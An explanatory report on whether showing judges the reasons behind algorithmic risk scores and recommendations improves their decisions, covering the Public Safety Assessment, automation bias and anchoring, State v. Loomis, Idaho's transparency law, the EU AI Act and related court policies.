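# Explaining algorithmic recommendations to judges: whether displayed reasons improve or distort their decisions

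## What judges are shown, and how to tell whether it helps

Judges increasingly see an algorithm's output before they rule. Researchers have most often studied risk assessment tools, which use a few facts about a defendant to estimate how likely he is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. Judges consult these estimates when setting bail and sentencing, and parole boards consult them when considering release. Some judges now also read drafts written by a language model. The judge still makes the decision. Lawmakers and regulators increasingly ask for an explanation with the output, hoping that judges who see the reasons for it will notice when it is wrong.

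Explanations may not improve judges' decisions. An explanation could make wrong advice more convincing, or it could leave the judge's decision unchanged. Experiments can determine which happens, but most of the early ones tested laypeople, as Yacoby, Green and colleagues point out in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022). What participants saw also varied considerably between these experiments.

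### One bail case through the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points-based tool used between arrest and trial. Its developers drew on about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 US jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that trains courts to use the tool. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, and many counties elsewhere use it.

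The Montana Court Administrator's Office's *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* (2026) is a sample of the page that Montana judges receive. It describes an invented defendant, born in 1984, whom police arrested in April 2026 for criminal trespass and theft. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) has nine questions, two of which have a sub-question. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points that each answer adds towards three predictions: failure to appear in court, a new arrest of any kind, and a new arrest for a violent offence. The Montana defendant's points add up as follows. A dash means that the factor is not used in that prediction.

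| Factor | Answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 23 or older | – | 0 | – |
| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Current offence violent and defendant 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
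| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearings, past two years | None | 0 | 0 | – |
| Missed hearing, longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| **Total points** | | **1** | **3** | **1** |
| **Result on the report** | | **2 of 6** | **3 of 6** | **No flag** |

In the last step, a table converts failure-to-appear points, which run from 0 to 7, and new-arrest points, which run from 0 to 13, into separate scores from 1 to 6. Violence points run from 0 to 7, and the report shows a flag at 4 or more. The weights differ a lot between factors. A pending charge adds 3 points towards a new arrest, and two or more recent missed hearings add 4 of the possible 7 points towards failure to appear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and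 judges, report that the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The calculation uses no machine learning, and anyone can repeat it with the public tables.

The Montana report gives percentages beneath the scores: people with this failure-to-appear score are 90% likely to appear, people with this new-arrest score are 75% likely to stay arrest-free, and people without the flag are 96% likely to avoid a violent arrest. These figures describe groups of people with the same score, and they change as local data come in. The *Montana Pretrial Release Guide* (2022) listed a 93% chance of staying arrest-free for the lowest new-arrest score, while Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) lists 90%. The initiative advises courts to express scores as a likelihood of success,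 so the judge reads "90% likely to appear" rather than "10% likely to miss court".

The matrix turns the two scores into a recommendation for the judge. It is a grid with the failure-to-appear score down one side and the new-arrest score along the other. In Montana's grid, scores of 2 and 3 lead to Release Level 1, so the report lists "Pretrial Monitoring Level 1, Passive" as the presumptive condition. Montana Courts describe that level as including minimal conditions and reminders of court dates.

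Statistics determine the weights used in the scores, but local officials write the matrix as a matter of policy. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that a committee, usually including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, pretrial staff and police, decides which release level goes in each box and which conditions go with each level. The committee considers local law and how many people the county can afford to monitor. Two counties can therefore set different conditions for people with identical scores.

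The policy has also changed. The first courts to adopt the PSA after 2013 used an older grid, the Decision Making Framework, which could recommend detention or money bail and could automatically move a defendant to a higher level because of the charge. New Jersey's version colour-coded its boxes from green to red and recommended "no release" for a murder charge regardless of the scores. In 2018 Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the PSA, replaced the framework with a matrix that applies only after the judge has decided to release the defendant. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges early adopters to drop the detention and money-bail recommendations, the automatic increases, and the colours orange and red. Researchers have not always adopted these changes. Yacoby and colleagues tested judges on a version of the older framework, with six options from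 A (release without conditions) to F (no release, or a money bond with maximum conditions).

### Score, recommendation, reasons and warning

The Montana page thus holds several things that studies of "algorithmic advice" often fail to distinguish. The 2 and the 3 are risk scores, which estimate the chance of an event and propose no action. Level 1 is a recommendation because it proposes a default set of conditions for the judge to order. She is free to order something else, but doing so overrides the recommendation. The initiative's training slides for Montana (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, 2025) state that the presumptive level does not "recommend" release or detention, which is true only in the sense that the judge has already decided that question when she turns to the grid.

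The nine answers are displayed reasons, meaning information about why the system gave this output in this case. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) requires every court to print them on every report along with the three scores. But these reasons are incomplete. The Montana page shows that the defendant has served a sentence before, but not that this answer supplied two of the three points behind the new-arrest score, or why a committee put Level 1 in that box. Explaining the score does not explain the policy half of the recommendation, which a judge might well disagree with.

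A warning is a general statement of the tool's limits that is the same in every case. The Montana specimen has none. A useful one could be based on the matrix guide, which states that PSA scores for people charged with domestic violence, sex offences or impaired driving predict only the general likelihood of a new offence or a violent one. The best-known warnings in American law concern COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool, and come from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A warning may lower a judge's confidence in the tool in general, but she cannot use it to tell whether the particular report in front of her is unreliable.

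### Five kinds of explanation

Designers have several ways of showing why a system gave its answer. Here is a one-line example of each for the Montana defendant. The percentages in the attribution and the earlier case are fictitious.

| Kind | Sample text |
|---|---|
| List of factors and weights | "Prior misdemeanor: 1 point. Prior sentence to incarceration: 2 points. Total 3, which gives a score of 3." |
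| Feature attribution | "Compared with the average defendant, the earlier sentence raises the estimated chance of arrest by 9 percentage points; age lowers it by 6." |
| Counterfactual | "Had another charge been pending at arrest, the release level would have been 2 instead of 1." |
| Similar past case | "Closest earlier case: aged 39, theft, one previous jail term. Released with reminders. Attended every hearing." |
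| Written rationale | "Court reminders should suffice, since the defendant has no violent convictions and no record of missed hearings." |

If a formula is short enough to print, a list of its factors and weights shows a judge the whole calculation, so the judge can check both the arithmetic and the inputs. For a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, designers instead use feature attribution, which estimates how much each input raised or lowered a person's result relative to a baseline, usually the average. For a simple points table, feature attribution would mostly repeat the points in another unit.

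A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the defendant's inputs that would have produced a different result. Formally, it is the altered set of inputs *x′* that minimises the distance *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = *y′*, where *x* is the defendant's actual inputs, *f* is the system, and *y′* is an output other than the one it gave. The sample line above follows from the public tables. A pending charge would add one failure-to-appear point and three new-arrest points, raising the scores to 3 and 4, which correspond to Level 2 on Montana's grid. Being 22 or younger would also have led to Level 2.

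Because the recommendation depends on only nine factors, Yacoby and colleagues could have a computer try every combination of answers for each defendant. They kept the combinations that were internally consistent, differed from the defendant's actual profile by a single edit, and changed the recommendation. One of their invented defendants had missed two or more recent hearings and received option D, a face-to-face meeting every two weeks. With one missed hearing he would have received B, a monthly phone call, and with a pending charge he would have received F. Changes this large should interest a judge who wants to know how far to rely on the recommendation, but the eight sitting judges in the study made little use of them.

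Showing judges similar past cases fits the way lawyers already reason from precedent. The usefulness of these cases depends on what the system counts as similar, and a judge who sees one well-chosen precedent does not see the similar cases that turned out badly. A written rationale is the form closest to a judge's own reasons and the easiest to absorb. It is also the least closely tied to the calculation, because a fluent paragraph can give good grounds for Level 1 without being a faithful explanation, meaning one that states the factors that actually produced the output.

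### Automation bias and anchoring

Two well-known biases could lead a judge to give the page too much weight. They are easy to confuse, and showing reasons might correct one but not the other.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available information that it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Suppose the court's database still lists as pending a charge that the prosecutor dropped a month ago, so the software moves the Montana defendant up to Level 2. If the judge orders Level 2 without checking the file, which records the dismissal, she makes an error of commission. Now suppose the trespass took place at a former partner's home and the police report describes threats, but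 the PSA page shows no violence flag. If the judge assumes from the missing flag that there is no problem, and so never considers a no-contact order, she makes an error of omission.

Mistaken inputs of this sort do occur. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had set some inputs to zero and produced wrong risk scores. The call workers saw a score from 1 to 20 and, for the highest-risk cases, a label that required a supervisor's approval before they could decline to investigate. They also had information from the call and the family's administrative records. They followed the tool less often when the displayed score was wrong, so automation bias is not inevitable. In the earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure made over-reliance worse, while accountability to others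 reduced it. Judges with crowded bail dockets face similar time pressure, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think the finding about accountability matters for elected judges.

Anchoring is the tendency of a number seen first to pull a later estimate toward it, even when the number is uninformative. A judge who reads "75% likely arrest-free" before forming her own view of the defendant will tend to give an estimate closer to 75% than if she had seen no number. This can happen even when she has read the whole file and knows the number is worthless, which is the main difference from automation bias, a failure to look for contrary information or to take it into account. Anchoring also requires a quantity, such as a probability, a bail amount or a sentence length, whereas automation bias can occur with a bare "release" or "detain".

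What displayed reasons can do depends on whether the judge is showing automation bias or anchoring. If she accepted the recommendation without checking the file, which is automation bias, a line reading "pending charge: yes" may prompt her to look there and find that the charge was dismissed. If the number itself shifted her estimate, which is anchoring, a list of factors underneath it comes too late, and the more obvious remedy is to hide the number until she has formed her own estimate. An experimenter can separate the two by varying the number at random, since anchoring would move estimates up or down regardless of merit, while automation bias appears only when the advice is wrong and the evidence against it is at hand. Asking judges isn't enough because, as Yacoby and colleagues caution, a judge who sincerely reports ignoring the PSA may still be affected by either bias.

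People can also show the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which they see a system err and then stop listening to it even when it is right. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias comes largely from cockpits and medical diagnosis, where there is a true answer that someone could in principle know, while algorithm aversion appears mostly in forecasts of what people will do. Bail decisions depend on such forecasts, so judges may trust an algorithm too little as well as too much.

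### Why agreement is the wrong measure

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A common way to evaluate a decision aid is to count how often people agree with it, but this can't distinguish the three because it ignores whether the advice was right.

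The upper half of the table uses 100 invented yes-or-no cases in which the advice is right in 70 and wrong in 30. Because there are only two answers, a judge who overrides wrong advice decides correctly. Before she sees reasons, she follows 70% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. The reasons might make her trust all the advice more, so that both rates rise to 90%, or they might help her tell good advice from bad, so that she follows 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. The lower half of the table does the same for a worse tool, which is right in only 40 cases.

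| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement with tool | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool right in 70 of 100** | | | | |
| Without reasons | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 70 | 58 |
| Reasons raise trust in everything | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 90 | 66 |
| Reasons help her discriminate | 56 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 68 | 74 |
| **Tool right in 40 of 100** | | | | |
| Without reasons | 28 of 40 | 42 of 60 | 70 | 46 |
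| Reasons raise trust in everything | 36 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 90 | 42 |
| Reasons help her discriminate | 32 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 56 | 68 |

With the better tool, the largest gain in correct decisions, from 58 to 74, comes with almost no change in agreement, so an evaluator who looked only at the agreement rate would conclude that the reasons had no effect. When agreement rises from 70 to 90, the gain is smaller, and the judge follows 27 wrong recommendations instead of 21. With the worse tool, the same rise leaves her with four fewer correct decisions.

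Let *R* be the number of cases with right advice and *W* the number with wrong advice, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of each that the judge follows. She then decides *aR* + (1 − *b*)*W* cases correctly. If she cannot tell right advice from wrong, *a* and *b* are the same number *p*, and the expression reduces to *W* + *p*(*R* − *W*). Whatever the quality of the reasons, greater trust then helps if the tool is right more than half the time and hurts if it is right less than half the time. Such a judge also cannot beat a tool that is right more than half the time. With *p* at 100%, she decides 70 cases correctly, the same as the tool alone. The judge who can tell right advice from wrong decides 74 correctly, and only in her case do judge and tool together do better than the tool alone.

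Counting correct decisions treats all errors alike, which a court may not want to do. Without reasons, the judge with the better tool makes 42 errors, 21 by following wrong advice and 21 by rejecting right advice. After the uniform rise in trust, she makes 34, 27 by following wrong advice and 7 by rejecting right advice. If following a wrong recommendation is more than two and a third times as bad as rejecting a right one, the reasons have done net harm despite the eight extra correct decisions. That ratio is plausible when the tool recommends detention.

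Agreement with the advice is also misleading because the judge may have reached the same answer by herself. Many experimenters therefore have participants decide alone, then show them the advice and let them decide again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure reliance and excludes studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or changes of decision. Of 729 search results, it kept 22 studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, 20 of which tested novices.

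All of this requires knowing which advice was right, which is hard to establish in bail cases. Wrong advice is common enough to matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, which found values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of those who will fail from those who will not. But if a tool gives a defendant a 75% chance of staying arrest-free and he is arrested, his arrest does not make the forecast a mistake. If the judge detains him, nobody learns what he would have done if released. The judge may also know things the formula leaves out, or have aims besides prediction, so overriding an accurate forecast can be sound.

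Experimenters can check whether participants decide well by planting a known error or using old cases whose outcomes are on record, but participants then have much less information than a judge has in court. Researchers who study real courtrooms can easily count overrides, but to tell whether an override was good, they must estimate what would have happened if the judge had decided differently.

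## What the law requires to be explained

Legal rules on explaining algorithms in court differ in who must receive the explanation and what it must cover. The recipient can be the judge, the defendant or the public. The explanation can cover the tool in general, including its method and record of accuracy, or its output in a particular case. Montana's report, for example, shows the judge the nine answers behind one man's scores, while the published points tables let anyone study the tool. Judges usually have a separate duty to give reasons for their own decisions, and courts have sometimes relied on that duty to compensate for a tool that nobody in the courtroom could explain.

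### State v. Loomis

The best-known American example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin allows the judge to weigh them at sentencing. The presentence report, a background document on the offender, came with a COMPAS assessment. Its three bars showed his risk of pretrial misconduct, reoffending and violent reoffending on a scale from 1 to 10, and all three were high.

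The presentence report included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor cited them as sentencing factors anyway. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision. When Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, a defence expert testified that the court did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people lived in Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused the request, saying he would have imposed the same sentence if the report had not mentioned COMPAS.

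Loomis then argued that the use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. His main complaint concerned a defendant's right to be sentenced on accurate information, which earlier cases had protected by letting defendants read and dispute the presentence report. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and disclosed neither the calculation nor the weights, so Loomis could see the bars but could not check how his answers had produced them.

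The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he could check the inputs. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as the number of times police had arrested him (12), and he and the judge had the same copy. In effect, the court accepted a list of factors without weights as enough of an explanation. This is a weak answer to his complaint, because such a list would reveal a wrong arrest count but not a weight that was mistaken or that a judge might find objectionable. A lawyer can look up the weights missing from the Montana page, but nobody outside Northpointe could look up the weights for COMPAS.

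Loomis also argued that COMPAS violated his right to an individualised sentence because it compares an offender with a group. The justices largely agreed with his description of the tool. They cited guidance from the corrections department that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. They still allowed judges to consider the score as one factor among several, because a judge remains free to disagree with it. The department expected its own staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases.

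Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS took gender into account. Because the method was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it did so. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared men with men. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the trial judge relied on gender.

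The court upheld the sentence without dissent. A Wisconsin judge may consider a COMPAS score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, or setting the terms of that supervision. She may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether community supervision is safe. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate, because a judge who concludes, partly from the score, that probation would be unsafe has nearly decided on prison. The trial judge's remarks followed this reasoning.

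The court added two safeguards. A judge who considers COMPAS must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. And every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must carry a written advisement that lists the limits on use and gives these five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked the proprietary nature of COMPAS to prevent disclosure of how it weighs factors or determines scores.
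- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
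- The developers did not design COMPAS for sentencing. They meant it for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole.

The court wanted officials to update these warnings as evidence came in, for instance by removing the caution about Wisconsin once someone had done the study. The warnings did not help Loomis himself. His trial judge had seen some of the limits on use in the presentence report but not the new cautions, and the justices excused this because the judge had given the score "little or no weight". They relied largely on the judge's own later account of this, which is poor evidence on the point that mattered most.

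Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. She thought a judge could weigh a COMPAS score along with other factors but could not depend on it for the sentence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have gone further and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. She also admitted that the court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and had received few answers. Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," but it had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

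### Idaho's open records

In 2019, Idaho's legislature passed a law to address secrecy in pretrial risk tools, with no votes against the final text according to the Idaho Legislature's record. *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), by the advocacy group EPIC, described it as the first state law of its kind.

Under the Idaho Code, all documents and data that a builder used to create or validate a pretrial tool must be open to public inspection, auditing and testing, as must written policies on how officials use it. If a court has considered a tool's output, either side may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score. Builders and users may not invoke trade secrecy to withhold this material from a party to a criminal case.

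Loomis would have wanted this, but Idaho's law would not have covered him because it applies to release before trial, not sentencing. The law also covers more than the score. The definition in the Idaho Code's *Pretrial risk assessment tools* includes tools that use a grid to recommend bail or release conditions, so the duty to open written policies should extend to a release matrix like Montana's. A defence lawyer could then question the committee's choices as well as the statistics.

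However, a county could comply with these provisions by publishing thousands of pages about a complicated model without giving the judge an explanation she could use. Open records also don't establish that a tool works. The bill first introduced in the Idaho Legislature (2019) would have required the state or county to validate a tool as free of bias before using it, but legislators dropped that condition. Under the Idaho Supreme Court's *In Re* (2024), Idaho judges have since January 2025 been allowed to consider only tools that the court has approved, currently the PSA and a tool from Virginia. They may keep using a tool only if someone validates it locally within five years and every five years after that. Idaho judges will therefore eventually lose access to a tool that has no local study, whereas in Wisconsin the judge had to be warned that the study was missing.

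### The European Union's AI Act

The *EU AI Act*, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which are listed in *Annex III*. Two entries matter to criminal courts. Point 8, on the administration of justice, covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to concrete facts. Point 6 covers systems that law enforcement authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. The Act defines those authorities broadly enough to include bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so a probation service's reoffending score could come under point 6 before it reached a judge. A separate provision bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

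*Recital 61*, in the explanatory preamble to the European Union's Act, gives the risks of bias, errors and opacity as the reason for the entry on justice. The entry also covers language models. The European Commission gives the example of a system that drafts decisions in small claims cases from structured case data and legal templates. The Commission considers such a system high-risk, and the exceptions for minor or preparatory tasks do not apply, because the draft is so close to the decision. The PSA is less certain to qualify, because the Act covers systems that infer their outputs, and a fixed points table that a clerk can add up by hand may fall outside that definition.

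For systems on the list, the main rule on information is Article 13. The provider, usually the company that built the system, must make it transparent enough for the "deployer" to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, such as a court. The provider must supply instructions for use that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations. Most of this information is about the tool in general. The instructions must also cover the system's capacity to provide information that helps to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not clearly require an explanation in every case. Information given to the deployer also may not reach the judge, because a manual that satisfies Article 13 could be kept by a court's computing department.

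Article 14, on human oversight, applies more directly to the judge. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. These people must also be able to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. The Act does not mention anchoring, and the steps it lists would do little to prevent it.

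Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about her on output from a listed high-risk system, except one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A defendant whose judge used a risk score could learn how the score was used in the ruling, but the article does not expressly entitle him to learn how the system calculated it. Other Union or national law may restrict the right.

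Articles 13, 14 and 86 no longer start to apply on the same date. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections include Articles 13 and 14, which now apply to AI systems used in courts from 2 December 2027. The later date of 2 August 2028 is for AI in regulated products, not courts' decision aids. The preamble attributes the need for changes partly to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. *Article 86* is in Chapter IX, which the regulation does not postpone, so it keeps its original date of 2 August 2026. The wording of all three articles is unchanged.

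Article 86 may be of little use to defendants in the meantime. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that gives the list in Annex III its legal effect is among those postponed. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them is also postponed, and defendants who do not know about a system are unlikely to ask for an explanation of it. If a system was on the market before the new date, the Act binds its operators only once its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that installs a tool in 2026 could therefore use it for almost four years before most of these duties apply.

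### "Meaningful information" and the judge who decides

European data protection law has included a right to an explanation for longer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people subject to them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. The case concerned a customer who sought an explanation after a mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment had rated her not creditworthy enough.

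The Court held that the company must explain, in concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles that it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her to what extent the result would have differed if her personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and the word "actually" implies that the explanation must be faithful. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Loomis had no such procedure. A Wisconsin judge could not have inspected the formula in private on his behalf, because Northpointe had not disclosed it to anyone involved in the case.

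The ruling applies only in part to a judge's decision aid. If a judge reads a score and then decides, the decision does not rest solely on automated processing. But in its earlier *SCHUFA* judgment (2023), which also concerned credit scores, the Court treated the score itself as the automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. If the same reasoning applied to judges, a litigant's right to an explanation would depend on how heavily the judge relies on the score, which the litigant and even the judge may not know. The reasoning may not carry over, though, because judges, unlike banks, have a legal duty to decide for themselves.

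The GDPR mostly does not apply to criminal courts. A separate 2016 directive governs personal data that authorities process to prosecute crimes or carry out penalties. Like the GDPR, it restricts solely automated decisions, but its right of access has no equivalent of the GDPR's wording on "the logic involved". *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is therefore more useful to someone in a civil dispute than to a defendant facing detention. Article 86 of the AI Act was meant to fill part of this gap, since it applies even when a human makes the decision.

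### What courts ask of their own judges

Courts have also written policies for themselves, mostly since language models became common, and these deal more with responsibility than with explanation. The October 2025 version of the guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for material issued in their name. It warns that a chatbot's answers may be inaccurate, incomplete or biased and need checking. But judges have no general duty to disclose the preparatory work behind a judgment, and the guidance does not create one for AI. A losing party still receives the judge's reasons but may not learn that AI helped with them.

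In March 2025, Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees most of the country's courts, adopted stricter rules in its Resolution 615. The resolution requires human supervision and forbids AI tools that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as grounds for a judicial decision. This ban would very likely cover a tool like COMPAS, however well its scores were explained. The rules for generative AI are more permissive. A judge who uses it to help draft a ruling may choose whether to mention this in the text, but the court's internal system must record the use for monitoring and possible audit, so the parties may not learn of it even though auditors can.

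Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, defends a principle that would support such rules. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), a court's authority to bind the parties depends on case-specific reasons that a human judge has written and can defend. He argues that statistical systems cannot supply such reasons because their outputs are correlations. On this view, even a good displayed explanation cannot replace the judge's own. But it is hard to tell whose reasons a judgment contains, because a judge who adopts a machine's draft may sign the same text as one who reached that view alone.

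### The behaviour that each rule takes for granted

The table sorts these rules by recipient and subject. It also lists the assumption behind each rule about what people do with the information.

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it covers | Assumed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin's written cautions | Judge | Tool in general | She discounts the score by roughly the right amount |
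| Wisconsin's independent grounds | Defendant and appeal courts | The judge's own decision | She knows what she would have decided without the score |
| Idaho's open records | Public | Tool in general | Outsiders look for faults and courts act on them |
| Idaho's right to the calculations | Defendant and prosecutor | This output | Lawyers find errors and show them to the judge |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Court and judge | Mostly the tool in general | A judge who understands the tool and knows about automation bias resists it |
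| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | This output's role in the decision | She can recognise a bad decision from the explanation and contest it |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Person subject to an automated decision | This output | She can spot wrong data or an unfair principle |
| English and Brazilian court policies | Mostly judges; auditors in Brazil | Limits and use of AI tools | A judge who remains responsible for a text checks it |

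*State v. Loomis*, a comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that Wisconsin's cautions are unlikely to make judges usefully sceptical. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about minority offenders does not learn how serious the problem is, and she cannot work it out herself because the method is secret. She therefore cannot tell how much to discount the score. The comment adds that legislators and professional bodies press judges to use these tools, and that a high score may anchor a sentence without the judge noticing. Experimenters have since begun to test these predictions about behaviour.

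The timing of an explanation matters as much as its content. The cautions and the information under Articles 13 and 14 are supposed to reach the judge before she rules, so they could change her decision. An explanation under Article 86 comes after the decision. It can help a defendant to appeal, but it can improve the original ruling only if the judge takes more care because she expects to have to explain herself. The findings on accountability that De-Arteaga and colleagues review give some reason to hope for this. Idaho's right to see the calculations could be useful before or after the ruling, depending on whether the defence lawyer has the time and skill to go through them before a bail hearing that may last only minutes.

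## Four views of what displayed reasons do

Three of the main views about displayed reasons predict how judges who see the reasons will decide, compared with judges who see only the same advice. A fourth view is that the defendant should have the reasons regardless of their effect on the judge.

### Reasons expose errors

Deeks (2019), in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that judges should insist on explanations for the algorithms they use in sentencing. Statutes often require judges to justify their sentences, which is hard if they relied on a score without knowing how it was produced. An appeal court may also reverse them for trusting a flawed tool. Judges have to make sure that sentences are accurate and fair, and knowing how the tool reached its result would help them find errors and bias in it. Deeks adds that an explanation may lead judges to question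 the algorithm's conclusion and so resist automation bias. She offers this only as a possibility, and supports it with a news article in which a computer scientist recommends something similar.

Yacoby and colleagues give an example of how this could work. Suppose a tool rates a defendant as high risk, and the explanation shows that he would have been rated low risk without one earlier felony conviction. This might prompt the judge to ask what the felony was and to lower her estimate of his risk if it was not violent.

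Deeks suggests that a judge might want an account of the whole tool, including the data behind it and how well it performs on new cases, while a defendant needs to know what counted in his own case. Either might want to test whether the result would change if the defendant were ten years older or had one fewer arrest. If a company claims trade secrecy, Deeks thinks a "surrogate model" might help. This is a readable model built by observing which outputs the secret one gives for which inputs.

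*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts should avoid surrogates. If a surrogate matched the original tool perfectly, Rudin argues, nobody would need the original. The two must therefore differ in some cases, and if they match in 90% of them, a judge cannot tell whether her case is among the other 10%. A surrogate can also predict the tool's outputs well while using different factors. Most tools for predicting reoffending use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in American data. A surrogate could therefore show race as the reason a black man was rated high risk, even though the tool never used his race. The judge would then be correcting for a fault that the tool's calculation doesn't have.

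Rudin instead proposes a model simple enough to read, so that the calculation itself is the explanation. Her best example of what a readable formula could show a judge is that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which the judge has to consider separately. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A judge who assumes that the score already covers seriousness may give seriousness too little weight, and a printed formula would show her that it is missing.

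Readable models also tend to use fewer inputs, so their reports are less likely to contain errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all reports will contain at least one error. If the errors are independent, the figure for 130 inputs is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. The same error rate would affect about 9% of reports from a tool with nine inputs, such as the PSA. A defence lawyer could also read all nine answers in a minute.

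Deeks accepts that explainable models are often less accurate, but Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability must conflict, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and past convictions. She cites a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise find only mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods. Courts may therefore lose little accuracy in this field by choosing a tool whose workings they can read.

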